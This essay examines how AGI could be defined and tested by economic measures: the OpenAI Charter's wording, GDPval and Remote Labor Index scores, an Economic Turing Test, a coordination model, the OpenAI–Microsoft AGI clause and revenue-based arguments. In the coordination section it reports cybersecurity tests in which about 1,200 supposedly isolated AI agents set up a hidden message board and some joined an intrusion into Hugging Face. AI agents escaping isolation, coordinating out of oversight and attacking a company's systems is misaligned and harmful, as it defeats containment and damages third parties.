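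DeepMind's levels cover only non-physical tasks, but the Charter does not exclude valuable physical work such as plumbing. If work that needs a body accounted for 40% of all pay, an AI confined to computers would have to outperform people at five-sixths of the remaining work to reach half of the total. If physical work accounted for more than 50%, no such AI could qualify. People who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive may therefore agree about language models and disagree only about robots.

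### Seventy years between two phrasings

In the 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers forecast that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that labor would not be fully automated until 2116, which illustrates how much such details can matter. They gave the first milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

Diffusion lag doesn't explain the 69 years between 2047 and 2116, because respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The main difference was that one question concerned tasks and the other occupations. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people read "task" as a narrow exercise and "occupation" as a whole working life.

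The dates are now outdated, because the researchers gave them before any of the models of the past three years existed. The gap is still a reason for caution when forecasting AGI under the Charter's definition, which matches neither question. OpenAI wrote "most" where the survey had "every" or "full", and left out "more cheaply".

### Putting prices on tasks

Several groups have tried to replace the phrase "most economically valuable work" with something they can score. OpenAI built GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations in nine major industries. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of these tasks, in which the AI acts as the sound technician for a five-member touring band. The brief describes who sings, who wears earpieces and what each musician wants to hear. The AI has to produce a one-page stage plan that shows where every microphone, amplifier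 and monitor goes and includes numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

Imas and colleagues report that leading models tied with or beat experienced professionals on 48% to 71% of GDPval's tasks in results from 2025. If GDPval were the Charter's test and ties counted as outperforming, AI would have reached "most" by the end of that year.

Few people drew that conclusion, and the stage plan suggests why. The brief contains everything the AI needs to know. A real technician would first have to get this information from five musicians, then set up the equipment at each venue and deal with any failures. GDPval measures a part of the job that can be done entirely in files. Imas and colleagues report a similar pattern on another company's tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine, where models scored 67% on self-contained tasks and 24% on work with many steps.

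The latest GDPval results do not compare AI with people at all. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gives them a web browser and a command line, then has a grader choose between two models' work without knowing which is whose. The results become Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In the usual form of that system, a model rated d points above another should win a share of

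1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. The scale fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so the leader should beat it about 82% of the time. No human has a rating, which means that the whole list could lie above or below a competent professional. Nor can one read progress off the ratings over the years, since Artificial Analysis (2026) moved the scale's anchor point in September.

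*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is closer to the market because it tests AI on paid freelance projects. It measures how often the AI's result is at least as good as the human professional's, and the best agent scored 2.5%. Another test of economically valuable work from the same year put AI at around half or more.

Scores on the freelance projects have since risen. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the figure of thirteen months before, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 leads the GDPval ratings. Fable 5.2 is 36 points behind it there, a gap within the margins of error, but completes about twice as many freelance projects. The two tests therefore do not measure a single quantity called "valuable work".

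Even a score above 50% would not settle whether AI had met the Charter's definition. The index covers only work that people can do remotely and sell as a separate project. Its score is also the share of projects completed, regardless of their price. If an AI succeeded at 41 projects worth $100 each and failed at 59 worth $1,000 each, it would score 41% but have done only 6.5% of the work by value. The score could also understate the share by value if the expensive projects were the easier ones.

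### The Economic Turing Test

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test that addresses several of these gaps. *Economic Turing Test*, an unsigned summary of the idea, describes an employer who hires a worker for a particular job for one or three months. If the employer later learns that the worker was a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Testers would use a representative basket of jobs, much as economists use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries. He calls the result transformative AI because he thinks "AGI" has too many meanings.

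This test is more exact than the Charter on almost every point. Autonomy means lasting one to three months in a job, the comparison is with somebody an employer would actually hire, and "most" means half of the money. Hiding the worker's identity removes prejudice and some of the effects of regulation from the result, so an actual employer judges the work and the test still stays close to measuring capability.

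I think critics focus on the wrong problem when they object that an AI could be good enough for half of all jobs and still go unused in organizations that are slow to change.

This objection counts against a measure of economic change, but not against Mann's test, which concerns what would happen if an employer did take the AI on. Their other objections are stronger. The 50% line is arbitrary, and a different line would give a very different date. Weighting by money also favors office work, where AI has advanced fastest, while physical labor may be what holds the economy back.

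Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is causing enormous growth and social change. That may be true, but it abandons the test of whether an AI could do half of all jobs. That question might have a clear answer years before we know whether AI has transformed the economy.

The basket also brings back the problem of the farm machines, because testers could keep the jobs of 2026 in it forever or replace them as the labor market changes, and either choice leads to the same odd results as before. The test is also slow. A three-month contract that began when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 would have ended after OpenAI released its successor.

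### Competence and coordination

All of these tests assess one AI at a time. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, the October essay that accompanies their paper on the fourteen-person economy, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that this is the wrong unit. They stress thresholds in how well agents coordinate as well as in their skills. Legg's old phrase, the ability to achieve goals, is still the starting point. But in an economy it is mostly organizations that achieve goals, and a good organization can do things that none of its members can do alone.

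The paper therefore gives every person and every AI two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as the coding and writing in the fourteen-person economy. Coordination is how well an agent works with others. In that economy, a firm with m members, competence L and average coordination c produces, per member,

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of keeping track of one another, and it shrinks output as the firm grows whenever c is below 1. Output per member is highest at a size of

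m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, like that of the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Competence does not appear in this second formula, so more skillful workers make a firm more productive but don't change its best size. Once coordination passes 1, there is no best size, because each additional member adds more to the others' output than it takes away. The paper calls such an AI supercooperative.

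Combining the two abilities gives four regimes.

| Regime | Condition | Result in the fourteen-person economy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least average competence and coordination, but not better than the best person at every task, and c below 1 | Everyone keeps a job and pay falls |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at every task, with c no higher than 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than specialists |
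| Supercooperative AI | c above 1, but not better than the best person at every task | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Better than everyone at tasks and coordination, and c above 1 | The giant firm remains, specialists still work in a small market, and coordinators do not |

Current AI seems well short of the coordination threshold. The paper cites an estimate by Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten copies would produce three to five times as much as one. This probably understates what teams are worth, because it leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which customers often pay for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats coordination as important, and describes groups of AGI agents, such as fully automated corporations, as a plausible route to superintelligence.

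The proposal improves on the Charter in two ways. First, none of its four conditions contains a price, so no regime can disappear because wages fell or people changed jobs. Second, the line at c = 1 is where coordination becomes strong enough, in this model, for a large market to pass from many small firms to one enormous one. No similar change happens to an economy when AI can do 51% of its work instead of 49%. Researchers can test in advance whether coordination crosses 1 by adding identical copies, each with a fixed amount of computing, and measuring how output grows.

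It also explains how models can score high while the economy changes little. A model might beat every individual on GDPval and still lose business to a team of people whose strengths fit together. Imas and colleagues see the clearest disruption so far on freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone. If they are right that working alone is the reason, the Remote Labor Index samples the part of the economy that AI can enter most easily.

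The definitions are unfinished, because the worked example and the general version set different requirements for minimal AGI. The worked example requires it to match the average person's competence, which is about 1.69. The general version requires only that the AI's abilities lie within the range that mixtures of people can reach. An AI identical to one of the two coordinators, with a score of 1 at both coding and writing, would meet the general requirement but not the one in the worked example.

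Someone also has to decide which skills go into the model. In the example they are coding and writing, and in a real application they would presumably be whatever skills firms need to make things that people buy. The market would then still determine which abilities matter through the list of skills, even though the authors removed its influence from the thresholds.

Coordination also counts in the model only when it adds to a firm's output. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board, and posted about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper lists this as a coordination failure because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, although by ordinary standards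 they coordinated well.

The paper's own examples fit poorly with Imas's description of the thresholds as based on how they transform the economy. With minimal AGI, all fourteen people keep their jobs if the alternative to working is worth 0.25. In another version, that alternative is worth 1, the AI scores 4 at both tasks, and its coordination slowly improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, firms made up only of people can no longer compete, and employment among the twelve specialists drops to zero. That AI is still only minimal AGI, worse than the best person at each task and far from supercooperative, yet it reduces employment more than superintelligence does in the main example.

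The proposal therefore makes the hybrid definition workable only by splitting it in two. Capability determines which regime an AI is in, and a separate model predicts economic outcomes from demand, the cost of computing and people's alternatives to work. A wrong prediction would not change whether the AI counts as minimal AGI. One prediction, that wages will move before employment does, can be checked with payroll data.

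## Profit as the test: AGI in OpenAI's Charter and contracts

When a promise or contract depends on AGI, someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and that person may stand to gain or lose a lot of money. OpenAI has made two such commitments. In its Charter, it promised to help a rival that was about to build AGI. In its agreements with Microsoft, it agreed to an "AGI clause", which changed the two companies' rights once AGI existed.

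### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it feared a late race to AGI with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

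The Charter does not appoint a judge, so OpenAI would decide. It would have to conclude that the rival had good values, was careful, and had a better than even chance of success. OpenAI would be estimating that chance from outside the rival's laboratory, without the best evidence. One executive might say 60% and another 30%, and nothing could show who was right until the two years were over. Anyone who argued for the higher number would also be arguing that the company should give up its lead product.

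Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally thinks OpenAI has reached AGI. If he is right, no rival can get there "before we do", and the promise has lapsed without anyone deciding to end it.

Microsoft may also have had a say in whether OpenAI could keep this promise. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, made the promise his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage in which Altman denies that the provision exists and Amodei reads it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. This account comes from one side of the dispute. Under such a provision, OpenAI could still have shelved its own project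 or lent staff to a rival, but Microsoft could have blocked a merger, the fullest kind of help.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the Charter's text the same in April 2026 as in an archived copy from March 2019. But the newer principles that Altman (2026) set out on April 26 in *Our principles* omit the promise to step aside. The closest statement in them is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. A company can do this and still compete, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

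That conclusion may be too quick, because OpenAI had made a related commitment to two state governments six months earlier. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions. According to Delaware News (2025), one is that the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts the promise to stop and assist among those principles. It adds that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

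OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and an attorney general could press the company about it. The attorney general would first have to show that a careful rival was more likely than not to build AGI within two years, and nobody has the job of judging that.

OpenAI's leaders now put more weight on the benefits of competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards. They also say that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies can keep competing under shared standards, whereas the Charter's promise requires one of them to stop.

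### From the Charter's words to $100 billion

The agreements with Microsoft went through five stages.

| Date | Who would decide, and how | What AGI would change | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit governed AGI; the contract closely followed the Charter's definition | Microsoft's license covered only "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI's announcement, and later the contract as a court exhibit |
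| 2023 | Decision-maker unclear; the test was an ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft would lose rights to AGI or, by some accounts, to all OpenAI technology | Press reports about documents for investors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and a panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to research methods | Both companies' announcements |
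| February 2026 | As before | As before | A joint statement that did not quote the definition |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Apparently nothing | Both companies' announcements |

In 2019 OpenAI needed capital for computing power, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Altman said that it was crucial to deploy AGI safely and to distribute its economic benefits widely (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The license fitted that aim because it let Microsoft sell pre-AGI technology while the nonprofit kept control of AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit would have been free not to sell AGI at all.

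The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter uses the plural "systems". The singular is an improvement because it rules out counting a collection of narrow machines as AGI, but the contract's definition keeps the Charter's other ambiguities.

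Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had already sued the company over AGI in a San Francisco court in February 2024. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), as reproduced by HackerNoon, alleges that OpenAI had reached the threshold of AGI and that what Musk called its founding agreement required it to develop the technology for humanity rather than for profit. As evidence, it quotes Microsoft scientists who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Either side could use that quotation, since it describes GPT-4 as both an early version of AGI and incomplete.

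A profit threshold looks like a much firmer test of AGI. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors about its 2023 agreement with Microsoft. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

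Other outlets summarized the same report differently. In The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system must both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the $100 billion. In Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, a model counts as AGI as soon as it generates that much profit. A narrow program that made enough money would therefore be AGI under Heise's version but not The Decoder's. The passage Willison quotes is the closest of the three to the documents, and in it the profit is necessary but may not be sufficient.

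The $100 billion figure was roughly the total that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive under the company's cap on their returns, and it has little to do with intelligence. OpenAI explained the cap as a safety measure, saying that a company with no limit on its returns might be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. A system that met the test could therefore generate enough profit to pay those investors everything they were due.

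On this reading the clause is less strange, because Microsoft would give up its claim on the technology only once the technology could deliver Microsoft's promised return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed at the Musk trial, in which Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money. A target is not a legal cap on returns, but $92 billion is close enough to $100 billion to suggest that much of the $100 billion was Microsoft's share.

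### From a panel of experts to fixed dates

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could previously make that decision alone (Microsoft, 2025).

The companies also reduced how much depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2028, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, including the right to be the only cloud provider through which developers could reach OpenAI's models. It would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods about two and a half years early, since that access otherwise ran through 2030. But it could have kept using OpenAI's models and products, including AGI, through 2032, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".

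Because of that last right, the clause no longer served its original purpose of keeping AGI out of the commercial license. Not For Private Gain calls the change "a poignant loss", because the nonprofit no longer had a right to govern AGI beyond its powers to make safety decisions and appoint directors.

A panel also has to apply a definition of AGI. Experts who define it by how efficiently a system learns could disagree with those who define it by paid work, even if they agreed on every fact about the model. In that case, whoever chose the panel would largely determine the verdict.

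In February 2026 the two companies stated jointly that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not quote the definition. The restructuring had removed the caps on investors' profits, so if the contract still referred to the maximum that early investors could earn, that maximum no longer existed. The companies may have dealt with this in October, but outsiders could not tell from the statement.

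Two months later they dropped AGI as a trigger. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI published on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue (Associated Press, *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step*, 2026).

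Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also linked the phrase to the clause. Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports both readings.

OpenAI's payments are reportedly 20% of its revenue. If AGI ended the payments and revenue were $50 billion a year, a one-year disagreement over when AGI arrived would be worth $10 billion. Both companies might therefore prefer a fixed date. They also had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds. But after seven years and at least three ways of deciding whether AGI had arrived, they replaced the question with two dates and a cap.

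OpenAI may since have signed another agreement of this kind. In February 2026, Reuters cited a report by The Information that Amazon was negotiating to invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or pursued a public listing (*Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, 2026).

The final filings confirm only part of this. According to GeekWire, they contain a "Mandatory Funding Event" that requires Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon blacked out the definition of the event. The claim that the event is AGI still rests on the earlier report. Brockman's remark is evidence against that claim if he was talking about all of OpenAI's contracts and not just the one with Microsoft.

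### Profit earned and the ability to earn it

A sum of money works well as a contract term because auditors check a company's profits and a court can read the accounts without having to decide what intelligence is. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could have settled whether Microsoft kept its rights by making claims about how important a breakthrough was. Musk could argue in 2024 that GPT-4 had reached the threshold of AGI, but nobody could have argued that it had earned $100 billion, because OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year.

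These advantages belong to profit that a company has already earned. The reported test concerned the *ability* to generate profit, which is a forecast. In simplified form, the total profit from a system is

Π = Σ (pₜ − cₜ) × qₜ − F

where pₜ is the price of a unit of the system's work in year t, cₜ is the cost of running it for that unit, qₜ is the number of units sold, and F is the cost of developing it. For profit earned, one looks these numbers up afterward. For the ability to earn it, someone has to choose them, and most of them depend on competitors, customers and the law.

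Suppose a system can do 10 billion hours of office work a year at a computing cost of $1 an hour. If OpenAI is the only seller and charges $20 an hour, its profit, ignoring development costs, is $190 billion a year, and it passes $100 billion in a little over six months. If a rival then releases an equally good system and the price drops to $1.10, OpenAI's profit falls to $1 billion a year, and at that rate it would take a century to make $100 billion. OpenAI's lawyers would argue from the $20 price and Microsoft's from the $1.10 price, even though the system is the same.

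Which reading applied could have decided whether the clause ever mattered. The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. A source had also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If OpenAI had to actually earn the $100 billion, it would have had about two profitable years to do so before that date, so Microsoft would probably have lost nothing under the clause. If OpenAI only had to show that it was able to earn that much, it could have tried to trigger the clause years earlier with a persuasive forecast.

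A test of ability can identify an AGI that its owner has not tried to sell, so it is closer to what people mean by AGI, but it brings back the dispute over whether a system counts as AGI, which the profit test was supposed to settle. A test of profit earned avoids that dispute but is a much worse guide to whether AGI exists.

### Profits without AGI, and AGI without profits

Large profits are not a sign of general intelligence. Nvidia, which no one considers an AGI, had a net income of $65.3 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, it would earn $100 billion in under five months.

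The contract was about AI systems, so it is fair to exclude Nvidia, which sells chips. But a narrow AI system could also pass the test. A program that only predicts which advertisements people will click could earn $100 billion for a large enough advertising business. To exclude it, the test would need a requirement about what the system can do, as in The Decoder's version, and that requirement alone would distinguish AGI from other profitable software.

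The reported threshold is also a running total with no time limit. An ordinary product that makes $5 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion in twenty years without improving. Inflation also lowers the threshold in real terms. At 3% a year, $100 billion in 2043 would buy what about $55 billion bought in 2023.

The opposite error, in which an AGI fails the profit test, is at least as likely. A developer could give an AGI away, as some companies already do with their models, and earn nothing from it directly. It could keep the system secret and use it only for research, which would add to its costs and bring in no revenue for years. Or several developers could reach AGI within months of one another and compete the price down to the cost of electricity and chips. In my example, customers who had been paying people $30 an hour would then save about $289 billion a year, and almost none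 of that would become profit for OpenAI.

OpenAI's own aims make low profits more likely. In his April principles, Altman writes that he wants "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" and much cheaper infrastructure. He also mentions "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". A company that had built AGI would have good reason to keep buying compute, because it could then run more copies of the system. It could report losses for as long as investors were willing to fund the expansion.

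Profit from an AGI can also go to a company other than its developer. Data centers supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in that record quarter, so a good part of the world's AI spending became profit for a chipmaker. If OpenAI built an AGI and Nvidia could raise its prices in response, Nvidia might earn the $100 billion rather than OpenAI. Who keeps the profit depends on which company is hardest to replace, and that may not be the one with the most intelligent system.

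A test of actual profit is harder to game than the ability reading, though it can still be gamed. Under the reported 2023 terms, OpenAI could have reached the threshold sooner by cutting research, or later by building more data centers. Such choices would change the date, but they would not by themselves produce $100 billion in profit. Under the ability reading, a company could change the result just by assuming a higher price.

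A worse problem is that a profit test comes late. Microsoft's 2019 license excluded AGI so that a nonprofit could decide whether to sell it at all. Under a profit test, that exclusion applies only once a system is able to make $100 billion, and if it must actually have made the money, it will already have been on sale for some time. A late test can work well in a contract meant to repay investors, but it works badly in one meant to let somebody stop and think before AGI reaches the market.

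The restructuring of October 2025 contains two triggers that do not mention AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. A court could easily check whether that had happened, but *Not For Private Gain* warns that the arrangement gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. It can do so without deciding whether the model is AGI, and before the model has earned anything.

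## Replaced wages as the test of AGI

Wages seem a better measure than profit because employers already pay people for the work an AGI could do, whoever ends up owning the AGI. But people who use wages as a test often confuse four quantities: AI companies' revenue compared with workers' total earnings, the total wages employers once paid for the tasks AI now does, the fall in average wages, and the fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

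These can differ widely for the same AI. Suppose national income is $15 trillion a year and workers earn $10 trillion of it, a labor share of 67%. AI then takes over work whose only cost was $1 trillion in wages. The people who did that work move into new jobs making things that nobody made before. The results depend on what the AI's owners charge and how well the new jobs pay.

| Measure | AI charges 1% of the old cost, new jobs pay as well | AI charges 90%, new jobs pay as well | AI charges 90%, new jobs pay half |
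|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, as a share of the original wage bill | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| Wages once paid for AI's work, as a share of the original wage bill | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average wages, adjusted for prices | Up 7% | Up 0.7% | Down 4% |
| Labor share | 67% | 63% | 62% |

If AI is cheap, revenue is tiny and the labor share hardly changes, because customers get almost all of the gain through lower prices. If AI is expensive, its owners keep most of the gain, so revenue is ninety times as high and the labor share falls. Average wages can rise or fall.

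Only the replaced wages stay at 10% throughout, so they track most closely what the AI is doing, but nobody records them. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, while the company's headcount had grown by about 170% in a year. AI could be said to have replaced most of the wages for writing that code, although Anthropic might never have paid people to write so much of it. Anyone who counted only lost jobs would probably find very few.

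Average wages and the labor share can also move in opposite directions without AGI. Kausik (2026) estimates that a falling labor share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced workers' share also raised output. Kausik also estimates that more automation would still raise wages in the US and eleven other industrialized countries.

### Patel's argument from revenue

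The best-known argument of this kind uses revenue. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. An AGI could do their work. (Patel defines AGI as, say, the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.)
3. Firms would find it much easier to bring in an AGI than to hire a person.
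4. So if AGI existed, firms would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
5. AI companies' revenue is about four orders of magnitude too low.
6. So today's models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

Most of Patel's detail supports the third premise. An AGI could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, but each new copy of a tested model would be as good as the last. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately and that an AGI could do so the same way. Patel therefore dismisses diffusion lag as "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities.

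Patel treats revenue as evidence about capability and doesn't define AGI by it. He also attributes the shortfall to models learning poorly on the job, an explanation that doesn't depend on revenue. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job, and these parts differ between laboratories and even from day to day.

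### The revenue gap in 2026

The fifth premise was too pessimistic even when Patel wrote it. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.7 billion and reported that OpenAI expected to reach $20 billion a year by December. Anthropic told investors that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That figure measures the value of the work rather than the pay, and it comes from a company that was about to sell shares, but it fits Patel's "tens of trillions". It was about 1,600 times the two companies' combined revenue, a gap of a little over three orders of magnitude.

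It has since narrowed. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

| | Late 2025 | Third quarter of 2026, times four |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.7 billion | $68 billion |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Both, as a share of $40 trillion | 0.06% | 0.27% |
| Factor still missing | About 1,600 | About 370 |

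These sums are rough. They leave out every other seller of AI, and the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI got an annual rate of $70 billion, when OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion. Some of the revenue also has nothing to do with wages, such as the money OpenAI has made since February 2026 from advertising in ChatGPT.

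Revenue has grown much faster than the companies expected. In 2025 Anthropic planned for $15.2 billion in 2026, but it took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of that year. By October 2026 it had raised its 2028 target from $70 billion to between $190 billion and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Even $200 billion would be 0.5% of $40 trillion. Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

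Patel predicted that by 2030 AI models would generate hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue without having automated all knowledge work, and that he would then be looking for whatever else was needed to reach trillions. Revenue now looks likely to reach hundreds of billions before 2030.

### Slow adoption and scarce chips

Patel's third premise answers the objection that firms need time to adopt AI, but only for a system that can take over a whole job, because such a system would fit wherever a person fits. If a system can do 70% of every job, somebody still has to reorganize the work around the missing 30%. Low revenue is therefore good evidence that no complete substitute for a knowledge worker has been on sale for long, but much weaker evidence that models are "nowhere near" being one. If a single missing ability, such as learning on the job, keeps firms from handing over whole jobs,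 revenue could be a hundredth of what an AGI would earn until someone supplies that ability, and then rise very fast. Patel himself thinks the impact of models that match the best people "might be quite explosive".

The comparison with immigrants also understates the legal barriers to using AI for paid work. Even a skilled foreign doctor may wait years for a license to practice, and an AI can't hold a license or be sued for malpractice. But most office work needs no license, so these barriers explain only part of the gap.

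Anthropic's sales figures show signs of both diffusion and better models. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 by September 2026, which looks like diffusion. But Financial Express also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning roughly that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. These firms had already adopted Claude, so they may be paying for better models, or they may have needed the year to find uses for the old ones. Separating these explanations would require tracking spending on an unchanged model, but customers move to a new one every few months.

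A shortage of computing power could also keep revenue low after AGI exists. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a method for turning computing power into any kind of useful work, so an economy can have AGI but very little computing power to run it. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If an AGI needed as much computing power as a brain, those computers could have run between 1,000 and 100,000 copies of it.

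The world has many more chips now, and an AGI might need far less computing than a brain. But if there were only enough chips to run a million copies, each doing work worth $100,000 a year, the system's revenue could not exceed $100 billion, about what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn together. The system would still be AGI under Patel's own definition.

### When the price falls

Patel's fourth premise moves from what workers earn to what firms would spend on AI, and this is the weakest step. AI revenue from any kind of work is

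R = W × p × q

where W is the wages that employers used to pay for it, p is the AI's price as a fraction of the old cost, and q is the amount of work that customers now buy, as a multiple of the old amount. If AI does work that once cost $1 trillion in wages, charges 1% of the old price, and customers buy the same amount as before, its revenue is $10 billion. Set against $40 trillion, that is 0.025%, and one might conclude that AI had barely begun to replace anybody. At the same price, AI could do all the world's knowledge work for $400 billion a year, which is less than four times what Anthropic and OpenAI now take in.

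Patel thinks competition between AI companies will stay fierce, with the leaders changing places every month or so, because rivals quickly copy each new advance. That is a good reason to expect low prices, since companies in that position usually have to cut prices toward the cost of running their models. Yet in the same essay he expects an AGI to earn trillions, which would be hard if competition kept prices that low.

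He could answer that people would buy far more knowledge work if it were cheap. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e stays constant, then q = p^(−e), and a price cut of 99% has these effects on a market that used to be worth $1 trillion:

| Elasticity | Work bought, compared with before | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | $10 billion |
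| 0.5 | 10 times | $100 billion |
| 1 | 100 times | $1 trillion |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | $10 trillion |

Nobody knows which row describes knowledge work as a whole, because its price has never fallen that far. People probably wouldn't want ten tax returns a year at any price, but they might want a thousand times as much software. Two AIs with the same abilities and prices can therefore differ in revenue by a factor of 1,000, depending only on what customers want.

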